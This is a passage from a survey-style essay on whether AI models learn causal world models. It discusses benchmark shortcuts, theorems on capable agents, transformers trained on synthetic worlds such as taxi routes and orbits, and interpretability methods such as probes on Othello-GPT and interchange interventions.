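A model that makes a wrong prediction may still have understood something. Predicting the exact path of a falling ball is harder than seeing that it will land to the right of a wall, and a good placement may need only the latter. It would be fairest to ask the model about the feature that makes the action work.

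Some agents succeed with even less information about what their actions do. ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent does household tasks, and the game lists the possible actions at every step. The list reveals which objects are present, since "take mug" appears only where there is a mug. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one trained agent solved 92% of new games and still solved 75% when the researchers blanked out every observation. Its success fell to 24% when they also added misleading entries to the list. A simple program that searched in a fixed order and read only the list solved every game. High scores on ALFWorld therefore require an agent to recognise the object and follow a routine, but not to know what its actions cause.

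An agent's failures can reveal more than its successes if it gets another try. *LEAF* (2026) tested robot-controlling agents on tasks with a hidden difficulty, such as a transparent lid over a container. After each attempt, the agents learned only whether they had succeeded. In 36 attempts at the task with the lid, no agent removed it. Even when the failure was obvious, such as a weighted card tipping off a shelf, the agents repeated the same choice in roughly 90% of retries. They ran on recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

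New agents that knew the hidden cause from the start succeeded in 75% to 100% of runs. They could use the cause to work out what to do, which is rung-2 reasoning. The other agents didn't work back from the failure to its cause, a step called abduction that begins Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals. But knowing the cause also reveals that the obvious choice is wrong. Researchers could tell another group only that their choice was wrong, and see whether those agents then find the cause themselves.

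The software around a model can also limit its performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. Claude Opus 5.0 scored 41 out of 100 for efficiency on it, but 100 when *VISTA* (2026) gave it a way to look back at every earlier image. With this memory, it finished all 25 public games with 57% fewer actions than people playing for the first time. Blind trial and error would probably take more actions, although the model may have seen the public games in training. Low scores in other interactive tests may likewise reflect poor access to past observations, so the physics puzzles are worth repeating with such a memory.

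### Theorems about capable agents

All these examples concern limited success, which routines or trial and error can explain. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what follows if an agent succeeds under a very wide range of changes. Their main theorem has four premises:

- The environment follows a causal graph that includes all common causes, though the agent may not observe every variable.
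- The agent makes a single decision, which affects its reward but not the environment. Placing a bet is an example.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent decides optimally after every local intervention, which changes a variable without regard to the values of the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions.

In almost all environments of this kind, the agent's decisions are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the reward. As in the causal hierarchy theorem, the exceptions have measure zero.

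The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient in the drug example will live. The tester announces that the patient will get the drug with probability q, and otherwise a perfect cure. If p is the chance of survival with the drug, the patient lives with probability qp + (1 − q). The agent should bet on survival when q is small and switch to death once the patient's chance of living falls below one half, which happens at q = 1/(2(1 − p)).

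An observer who doesn't know p can vary q and see when the agent switches. If it switches at q = 2/3, then p = 0.25, the correct rung-2 figure. An agent that used the 74% from the hospital's records would never switch, because it would always put the patient's chance of survival at 74% or more. Other mixtures reveal other probabilities in the same way, and together these probabilities determine the graph.

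If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best possible, the observer can still recover an approximate causal model, though it may omit weak causal links. For small shortfalls, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change.

This theorem assumes that the agent's decision can't affect the environment, so it leaves out agents that press buttons or move objects. Richens and colleagues cover such agents in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They consider an agent that sees the whole state of its environment and can achieve a wide range of goals, including ones that require long sequences of steps, with a limited rate of failure. They conclude that the agent's choices contain an approximate model of how likely each action is to lead from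 one state to another.

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp 70% of the time, and the agent can choose between two goals for the next ten presses, "the lamp lights at most k times" and "the lamp lights more than k times". A capable agent picks the likelier goal, so it chooses "more than k" when k is 6 or less and "at most k" when k is 7 or more. The switch between 6 and 7 shows that the chance is about 70%, and longer sequences of presses give a more exact figure.

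The same paper proves that an agent looking only one step ahead need not have such a model. To light the lamp on the next press, the agent has to know which button is most likely to work, but not how often each one works. Success on a short task may therefore show only that the agent can rank its options. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything.

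### What the theorems leave open

None of the tests described above comes close to establishing the premises. The 2024 theorem requires good decisions under every mixture of interventions, but a benchmark tries only a few changes, and the untested ones may be those that would expose a missing causal link. The robot agents in *LEAF* failed after a change as small as adding a lid. Such a failure shows that an agent doesn't meet the premises, but the agent may still have a causal model and use it badly.

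The timing of the agent's learning also matters. Suppose an agent knows nothing about drugs, but can make thousands of practice bets after each intervention before we record its decision. Its final decisions would be excellent, and an observer could recover the causal graph from them. But the information would have come from the practice, and the agent would have had no causal model beforehand. We can use the theorem to infer what an agent already knows only if the agent adapts with little or no new experience.

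The theorems prove that someone with full access to a capable agent's choices could calculate a causal model from them, but not that the agent has such a model inside it. A causal model could also be calculated from a huge table that listed the best decision for every situation. Richens and colleagues compare their result to the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of rationality acts *as if* maximising expected value according to some set of beliefs. Unlike the beliefs in Savage's theorem, which may be false, the model recovered from a successful agent has to be roughly accurate. But neither result shows how the agent gets from input to choice.

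If the agent had to handle a very large number of situations, the table would be too long to store, like the rule book in the Chinese room. But a compact system might still spread the structure of the environment over many mechanisms that no one could recognise as a causal graph. Researchers need to examine the network to find out whether it does this.

Pearl's remark that reinforcement learning reaches "level one and three-fourths" is compatible with both theorems. The program he had in mind learns only how often each move has worked, so it resembles the agent that looks one step ahead. The theorems show that an agent that succeeds across nearly all interventions or goals must have rung-2 knowledge, however it was trained. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may therefore not get past Pearl's level, but broad enough success would show that it had.

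Even perfect success of this kind would not show that a model can reason at rung 3. The results of the trial described earlier fit both a treatment that does nothing and one that saves half the population and kills the other half. If nothing observable distinguishes the two halves, an agent that chooses treatments will do equally well under either hypothesis, so its choices can't show whether it knows what would have happened to a patient who died if the agent had chosen differently.

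## What do models trained on a known world show?

Experiments with models trained on a known world show that next-token prediction can produce a usable causal model, but that excellent prediction doesn't guarantee one. Researchers invent a world, or choose one whose rules they know exactly, and train a model from scratch on data generated from it. Because they know what is in the training data, they can withhold a type of answer and be certain that the model wasn't trained on it, whereas a commercial model's correct answer may have come from a page that nobody checked. They also know the true mechanism and can look for it inside the network. The worlds are very simple, though, so the results are better evidence of what this kind of training can do than of what any commercial model has learned.

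### Counterfactuals without worked examples

Pearl argued in 2018 that machines trained to predict were stuck on the first rung. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested this with a transformer that read only text about small invented causal models. Each causal model has four variables, which follow the equation

Vⱼ ← Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ,

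where Uⱼ is a small random disturbance and the sum covers the variables that come before Vⱼ. Every weight w is −1, 0 or 1, and a weight of 0 between two variables means that there is no arrow between them. With six weights for the possible arrows and four for the constants, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different causal models.

Each causal model has a four-letter name. The training text contains two kinds of line. A data line names a causal model, sets at most two variables to chosen values, and lists the resulting values of the variables. An inference line reports one or two observed values, sets at most two variables, and gives the correct counterfactual mean and standard deviation for each variable. For example, suppose V₂ ← V₁ + 1 + U₂, and we observe V₁ = 1.0 and V₂ = 2.2. The disturbance U₂ must have been 0.2, so if V₁ had been 3.0, V₂ would have been 4.2. The data lines would show only that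 setting V₁ to 3.0 usually makes V₂ about 4.0.

For 1,000 of the causal models, the training text had data lines but no inference lines. On counterfactual questions about these models, the transformer's estimates of the mean were off by an average of 0.016, compared with 2.24 for a baseline that always gives the average answer. Its error was almost the same (0.017) for the causal models with both kinds of line. The transformer writes numbers in steps of 0.1, so most of its answers must have been the closest values it could write.

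The transformer couldn't have memorised answers that were never in its training text. In a longer version of the paper, Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it must have discovered the structure of each causal model from the data lines and combined this with a method of counterfactual inference learned from other causal models. Alternatively, it could have got part of an answer from the causal model's name. The names are numbers written in letters (ARTQ stands for 12,002), and if the numbers follow the weights in some systematic order, causal models with neighbouring names have similar weights. Testing the transformer on causal models for which it had seen neither kind of line would show how much the names help.

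Butkus and Kriegeskorte also used probes to look for the weights in the network's activations just after it had read a name. Guessing would be right a third of the time. At the best layer for each weight, the probes were right between 50% and 100% of the time, and between 65% and 77% for seven of the ten weights. The transformer's answers were nearly perfect, so it must either hold the rest of the information in a form these simple probes can't read or work it out later in the line.

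In the published example, the researchers altered the activations in layer 3 until the probe's output for the weight from V₁ to V₂ changed from 0 to 1, which amounts to adding an arrow. The transformer's answers then matched the correct ones for the altered causal model. This suggests that the transformer uses the representation the probe found. Such an exact match is puzzling, though, because the probe at that layer was right about this weight for only 40% of the causal models held out from its training. One example is weak evidence, but Butkus (2025) mentions that the longer paper has more quantitative results.

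The experiment shows that a network trained only to predict the next token can acquire a causal model. It is also a counterexample to Zečević and colleagues' conjecture that correct causal answers are always repeated facts. But the transformer had help climbing Pearl's ladder, because its training text described interventions on every causal model, and each pass through that text included about 580,000 worked counterfactuals about the other 58,049 models.

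Those worked examples also gave the transformer an assumption it needed to answer counterfactual questions. Experimental results usually aren't enough to answer such questions, as the causal hierarchy theorem implies. They are enough here only because every equation adds up a variable's causes and a disturbance, and the inference lines reveal that the equations have this form. The study leaves open whether a network could develop a counterfactual method without seeing one applied, and whether the result extends to larger causal models or to ordinary language.

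### Learning from observations alone

Other researchers have trained models on data without interventions. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained transformers to forecast simulated time series, then measured how sensitive each forecast was to each past value. From these sensitivities they could infer which variables influenced which, about as accurately as with established methods or better. In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) found that transformers trained on sequences from simulated random processes learn the patterns of independence that methods for discovering causes rely on.

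Neither result contradicts the hierarchy theorem. Wang and colleagues prove that the forecasting probabilities determine the causal graph, assuming that every cause comes at least one time step before its effect, that the transformer sees far enough back, and that hidden factors don't create misleading links. The proof applies to any model that fits those probabilities, not just transformers. The researchers extracted the graph themselves, so their result doesn't show that the network could use it to answer a question about an intervention.

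### When observations and experiments disagree

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, built worlds in which a hidden confounder makes X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X actually raises Y. Small transformers received four records from a world and had to predict Y for several values of do(X). Xun trained a separate network for each type of evidence and tested it on 50 worlds:

| Records given to the network | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
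|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations and two experiments on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four experiments on X | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The records are noisy, so even a perfect reader of the experiments would get the direction wrong in about 9% of worlds. The four wrong answers in the last row are no more than we would expect from this noise.

The middle row is the most informative. When Xun deleted the observations and left only experiments, the same network got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. With four experiments alongside the observations, it was right in only four of eight. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the network had learned to use experiments and that the observations interfered with this.

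The failure in the first row is less convincing. Four observations can't reveal the direction of an effect when there may be a hidden confounder, and Xun chose the test worlds because the correlation is misleading in all of them. If correlation and effect usually agreed in the training worlds, following the correlation was reasonable. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that a larger share of interventional examples in training didn't help networks that saw only observations during the test.

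### Fine-tuning language models on an invented world

Existing language models can also learn about an invented world through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. The 2026 study *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* generated a world with a known causal graph and on-off mechanisms, described it in text, and fine-tuned language models on the descriptions. Learning from these descriptions resembles the way models acquire most of their knowledge, unlike solving a puzzle stated in a prompt.

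The models learned individual mechanisms. They could also handle a change in how often different situations occurred if training had included some examples of the change. But they struggled to combine causal links into new chains, handle scenarios with a new structure and transfer what they had learned to related tasks. This pattern fits the study's conclusion that the models had absorbed local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the world.

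The transformer trained by Butkus and Kriegeskorte did combine what it had learned, perhaps because its training included tens of thousands of causal models with worked answers. Descriptions of how a world behaves do less to make a network learn a general method. The failures with chains could also have a simpler cause. A model may have learned both links but be unable to retrieve and combine them in a single step. Letting it write down each link before answering would test this.

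The type of training matters too. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on questions about generated causal graphs, varying which of Pearl's rungs the questions came from. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalized better to other rungs than models trained to imitate given answers, but only for some combinations of model size and training rung. Reinforcement learning helped mainly when the model could already reason fairly well.

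### A taxi driver's map of Manhattan

The best-known evidence that a model can predict well despite having a poor model of the world comes from taxi routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of compass directions and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The real street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. The transformers predicted legal turns nearly 100% of the time, and the ones trained on direct routes usually found the shortest path.

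Legal moves are weaker evidence that a model tracks the board than they seem. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore compare longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection, the same continuations are legal after both, and a model with a correct map should treat the routes alike. If the routes lead to different intersections, the model should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other. The transformers did badly on these tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the transformers' routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that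 don't exist.

Performance also broke down when the researchers forced detours. A detour is a simple intervention, since it replaces the driver's choice of turn and leaves the streets as they were. Someone with a map would plan a new route from the new position. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the true map.

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported in *World Modeling in Transformers* that one of these transformers, the one trained on random walks through the city, contains an accurate map after all. From its activations they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and the representation of an intersection almost always indicated which turns were legal there. To check whether the map included streets, they inserted the representation of one intersection, gave the transformer a turn, and looked at which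 intersection's representation grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%.

The transformer also uses the map. Beckmann and colleagues changed its internal representation of its position to an intersection next to the destination, then checked whether its next turn would reach the destination from there. For 99% of the intersections they could test, it did in at least one ride.

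They trace the illegal turns to errors in how the transformer represents its current position. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their representations overlap and interfere with each other. Late in a ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current position weakens, and a wrong intersection can become the most active. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. In that test, 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn, and with forced detours 26% did. Strengthening the position signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

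The comparison of continuations has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection. The transformer's internal position was correct after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The errors in those 94 came later, during the continuation.

So it was a mistake to infer from this transformer's incoherent routes that its map was incoherent. The practical warning still stands, because an accurate map is of little use if the model keeps losing track of the taxi's location. The finding may not extend to the transformers trained on direct routes, because their training data contained less varied journeys.

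### The inductive bias probe

Vafa's group followed the taxi study with a test of how a model learns something new. An *inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow many. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reason that a model that has learned how a world works should generalise in terms of that world's states. Despite its name, their inductive bias probe doesn't read a network's activations. It works in four steps:

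1. Choose the world model to test for, and list its states.
2. Make a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune the network on this dataset and record its answers for new inputs.
4. Repeat with many such datasets, and check whether inputs in the same state get the same answers while inputs in different states tend to get different ones.

One of their worlds is a line of five positions. An agent starts at the left end and can step left, step right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. Suppose the dataset labels each position 0 or 1 at random. A network that uses the agent's position to predict labels should give these two sequences the same label, even if it was trained on a label for only one of them.

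Every network trained on this world made legal moves 100% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 for treating the same position alike and 0.92 for telling positions apart. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. The networks were more likely to confuse positions that allow the same moves, such as the three in the middle. In the board game Othello, networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the correct one.

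Beckmann and colleagues found something similar inside the taxi transformer, which stores intersections with the same legal turns close together. This grouping was useful because a turn chosen for the wrong position was often legal at the true one. A model can therefore group states by their legal moves and still have a detailed map.

The probe may also underrate what a network has learned. By its measures, the transformer trained on Othello games had no better grasp of the board than an untrained copy. Yet when both then learned to tell which player had more tiles, the one already trained on Othello games was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the other. The earlier training must have taught it something about the board that helped with the new task.

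### An orbit predictor without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues' main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

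The fine-tuned transformer did poorly on the inductive bias probe, often making similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in similar ones. The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict force, then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws, all meaningless. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses and distances.

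Part of this comparison is unfair. A planet much lighter than its star follows the same path whatever its mass, so its mass can't be inferred from its positions, but the force on it depends on that mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this to some extent by giving the transformer two force values from each test orbit. In another experiment on our own solar system, they scaled each planet's forces to the same maximum, which removes the problem, and the predictions were still poor. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where mass does affect the motion, and again found a meaningless law. So the missing masses can't explain the whole failure.

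A deeper explanation is that every orbit in the training data is undisturbed, and Kepler's ellipses predict undisturbed orbits well. Newton's law is needed when something disturbs the orbit, such as a passing star pulling on the planet. The training data included no such case, so nothing in them favoured Newton over Kepler. As with the two lamps, the observations fit more than one mechanism.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data surely included Newton's law. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five orbits, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the other forces. Most of the predictions were poor. However, they didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and writing out hundreds of values tests many abilities besides physics. The models are also old now.

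### Retraining the orbit model

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Kepler to Newton* whether a different set-up would make Newton's law appear. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring tokens stand for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training to keep small errors from building up.

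They then varied how many past positions the transformer could see. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (0.9). With two positions, the results reversed, with 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newtonian physics because they give the planet's location and velocity, but they are too few to draw an ellipse from geometry alone. The transformer with 100 positions made more accurate forecasts, so developers who cared only about prediction would have chosen the one that follows Kepler.

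The force result is less impressive than it looks. Over a short time step Δt, Newtonian motion approximately follows

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

The acceleration, which is proportional to the force, is therefore close to a fixed combination of the two inputs and the output. A probe could recover it from any accurate predictor that keeps its inputs available, whether or not the network calculates a force. All the simulated planets also orbited the same star, so the experiment can't show whether the transformer learned how mass affects the force. Liu and colleagues didn't use the inductive bias probe, which might have given a different result.

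An intervention would be a better test. Researchers could change the planet's velocity halfway through an orbit and ask for the next positions. A transformer that had learned Newton's law should predict them correctly from the new velocity, but one that fits an ellipse to the whole record would get them wrong, because the earlier points belong to a different ellipse.

### A system that knows only the physics of 1911

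Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that uses the history of physics instead of an invented world. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported the proposal in October 2026.

The system couldn't recall the theory if its training text were free of later material. That would be hard to ensure, because modern editions of old books have new introductions, and a single misdated article could contain the answer. Even clean text would include some of the steps toward it. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and his idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's law doesn't explain.

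Success would be strong evidence that the system does more than match patterns, but failure would mean little, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. Suppose a system with a good causal model of physics had a 2% chance of success and one without such a model had a 0.01% chance. Success would multiply the odds that the system has a good causal model by 200, while failure would lower them by only about 2%.

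Easier targets would make failures more informative. Researchers could ask the system to predict the results of ordinary experiments first performed after 1911. These are rung-2 questions with recorded answers, and there are enough of them to compare the system's success across fields. The developers would also have to keep hindsight out of the design. For example, Liu and colleagues made the force easier to find by showing the transformer only two positions, a choice that comes naturally to someone who already knows Newton's laws.

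## Can a causal model be found inside the network?

Researchers have found states inside networks that work like the variables of a small causal model, but nobody has yet shown in this way that a commercial language model holds a causal model of the world. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that scientists can record and alter almost anything in an artificial network, which they can't do with a brain. They can therefore look for a causal model by experimenting on the network itself.

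### What a probe can read

The simplest tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal activations. Researchers record the activations for many inputs, label each input with the fact they are looking for, train the probe on some of these examples and test it on the rest.

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training data listed only the squares played, such as "C4", and didn't include the board or the rules. The transformer's top prediction was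 illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network hadn't just memorised games.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, a two-layer probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This control matters because even an untrained network preserves some information about its input, and a powerful probe can compute the answer from that.

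Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explain why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by colour. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe must combine ownership with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two can do that. So a probe may fail because the researchers looked for the wrong variable.

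A successful probe can mislead too, because the network may never use what the probe reads. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that is active when the subject of a sentence is feminine but has no outgoing connections. A probe could read the subject's gender from this neuron perfectly, even though the neuron can't affect the output. Real networks can contain similar information by accident. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, showed that linear probes can tell from Othello-GPT's activations whether a move broke the rules and which rule it broke. They leave it to later work to find out whether these activations affect the network's predictions.

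### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues gave it part of a game and adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the adjustment in the later layers, which would otherwise have drawn on unedited information, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The average would have been 2.68 if the edit had not affected the predictions.

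Half of the edits produced boards that can't arise in a legal game, so the network can't have memorized the right moves for them during training. It made even fewer errors on these boards, 0.06 per position. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding to the activations a fixed pattern of numbers that stands for "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they erased a disc this way, the network made 0.02 errors on average.

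These edits are interventions in Pearl's sense. They show that the board affects the predictions, but not that every prediction depends on it. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, Othello-GPT often settles on the legal moves in a layer before the one where its board is complete. Editing the board still worked late in the game, so the network probably has more than one way of finding legal moves.

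### Many local rules

The edits also don't show how the network works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that it combines many rules, each about a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistake. The researchers' best guess is that the network has only such rules, though they can't rule out that it has also learned a single concise algorithm.

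Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for these rules by computer. In one layer, short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. The researchers then switched off the neurons that respond when a particular line of discs makes a move legal. With the centre of the board excluded, the move's probability fell by an average of 6.2 percentage points when that line made it legal, and by 3.1 points when a different line did. The neurons do part of what their rules describe, but other mechanisms must contribute. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports a test of one specific set of rules, which gave mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out readable rules.

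A network that uses local rules can still contain a causal model. An ordinary program for finding legal moves in Othello also makes a long series of local checks, one square and one direction at a time. Othello-GPT has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it can't update its board one move at a time as a person would, and has to work out much of it in parallel. The rules do have to work together, and in Othello-GPT they appear to use the same internal representation of the board, because changing one disc in it changes the predictions for the moves that depend on that disc.

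The result depends on the training data, though. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa's group found that a version trained on championship games sometimes accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another, even though both lead to the same board. The version trained on random games doesn't have this problem.

### Attention and causal graphs

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, looked for causal graphs in a transformer's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a structural causal model where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a disturbance, the total influence of each variable on the later ones forms a triangular table of numbers. Attention forms a triangular table too. They treat it as if it held causal influences, and use statistical tests of independence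 to derive a separate graph for each game. In one Othello game, the first move flips a disc that makes the third move possible, and the derived graph has an arrow from the first move to the third.

Rohekar and colleagues applied the method to an Othello model and a chess model, both trained on games that people played to win, and tested the models on random legal games. The models were more likely to predict a legal move when the derived graph was clear. Removing the parts of the attention layer with the clearest graphs did more damage than removing the parts with the least clear graphs. This suggests that attention picks out which earlier moves matter. But the causal interpretation depends on the assumed analogy, and they acknowledge that attention captures correlations and supports only rung-1 inference.

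Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, study a simpler task in which each token depends on at most one earlier token, according to a hidden graph. They prove that training a simplified two-layer transformer on this task makes its first attention layer copy the graph. Early in training, the adjustments to that layer reflect how much information each token carries about each later one. Information can only be lost along a chain of causes, so a token's direct cause carries the most information about it.

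In both studies, the arrows run between positions in a sequence, and the order of the sequence fixes their direction. Text often mentions an effect before its cause, so a graph of which words depend on which does not by itself show how, for example, a drug affects survival.

### Copying a state from one run to another

Causal abstraction is a more general way to test what a network computes. Researchers propose an algorithm and say which part of the network holds each of its variables. The network implements the algorithm if intervening on that part always has the same result as intervening on the corresponding variable. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines formally and which takes four steps:

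1. Run the network on one input, the *source*, and record the state that supposedly holds the variable.
2. Run it on another input, the *base*, but replace that state with the recorded one.
3. Let the network finish, and note its output.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, and check whether the outputs match.

Suppose a network computes "(A and B) or C", where each input is 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm first computes S = (A and B), and then S or C. In a network built this way, one neuron has the value max(0, A + B − 1), which is 1 only if A and B are both 1. A second neuron copies C, and the output is 1 if either neuron is active.

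Suppose the base input is A = 1, B = 0, C = 0, which gives an output of 0, and the source input is A = 1, B = 1, C = 0. Copying the first neuron's value from the source to the base changes the output to 1. The algorithm also outputs 1, because S is now 1 even though the base input still has B = 0.

Now consider a rival network that computes the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)". One neuron holds "A or C", another holds "B or C", and the output is 1 if both are active. The rival gives the right answer for all eight inputs, so no ordinary test can tell the networks apart. But if a researcher supposes that its first neuron holds S, the swaps expose the mistake:

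| Base (A, B, C) | Source (A, B, C) | Algorithm after the swap | First network | Rival network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = (pairs of base and source for which the outputs match after the swap) / (all pairs tested).

With eight inputs there are 64 pairs. The first network matches the algorithm on all 64, scoring 100%, while the second matches it on 44, scoring 69%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a similar case, a small network that was right on all four of its possible inputs but gave the wrong output after six of 32 swaps. Training it on the swaps corrected all six.

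A high score can mean little without a baseline. In the example, an inert neuron would score 81%, because the swap should leave the output unchanged in 52 of the 64 pairs. On the other 12 pairs, the first network is right every time, the rival is right four times and the inert neuron is never right. Reporting those 12 pairs separately is more informative.

Real networks rarely store a variable in one neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the method to variables spread over many neurons. A computer searches for a way to rotate the axes of the activations so that swapping values along one or a few of the new axes has the effect the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied a version of this search to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on the task of saying whether a price lay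 between two limits. Alpaca appeared to check each limit separately and then combine the results.

### Can a flexible mapping fit any algorithm?

Because a computer searches for the mapping, it may find one that says more about the search than about the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can take any form, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

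- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces different activations, a mapping can recover the input from them, calculate any variable in the algorithm, and select new activations that lead to the required output. The mapping then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to preserve its input and produce an answer.

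This also happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, untrained language models scored about 100% on the swaps, although they couldn't do the task at all.

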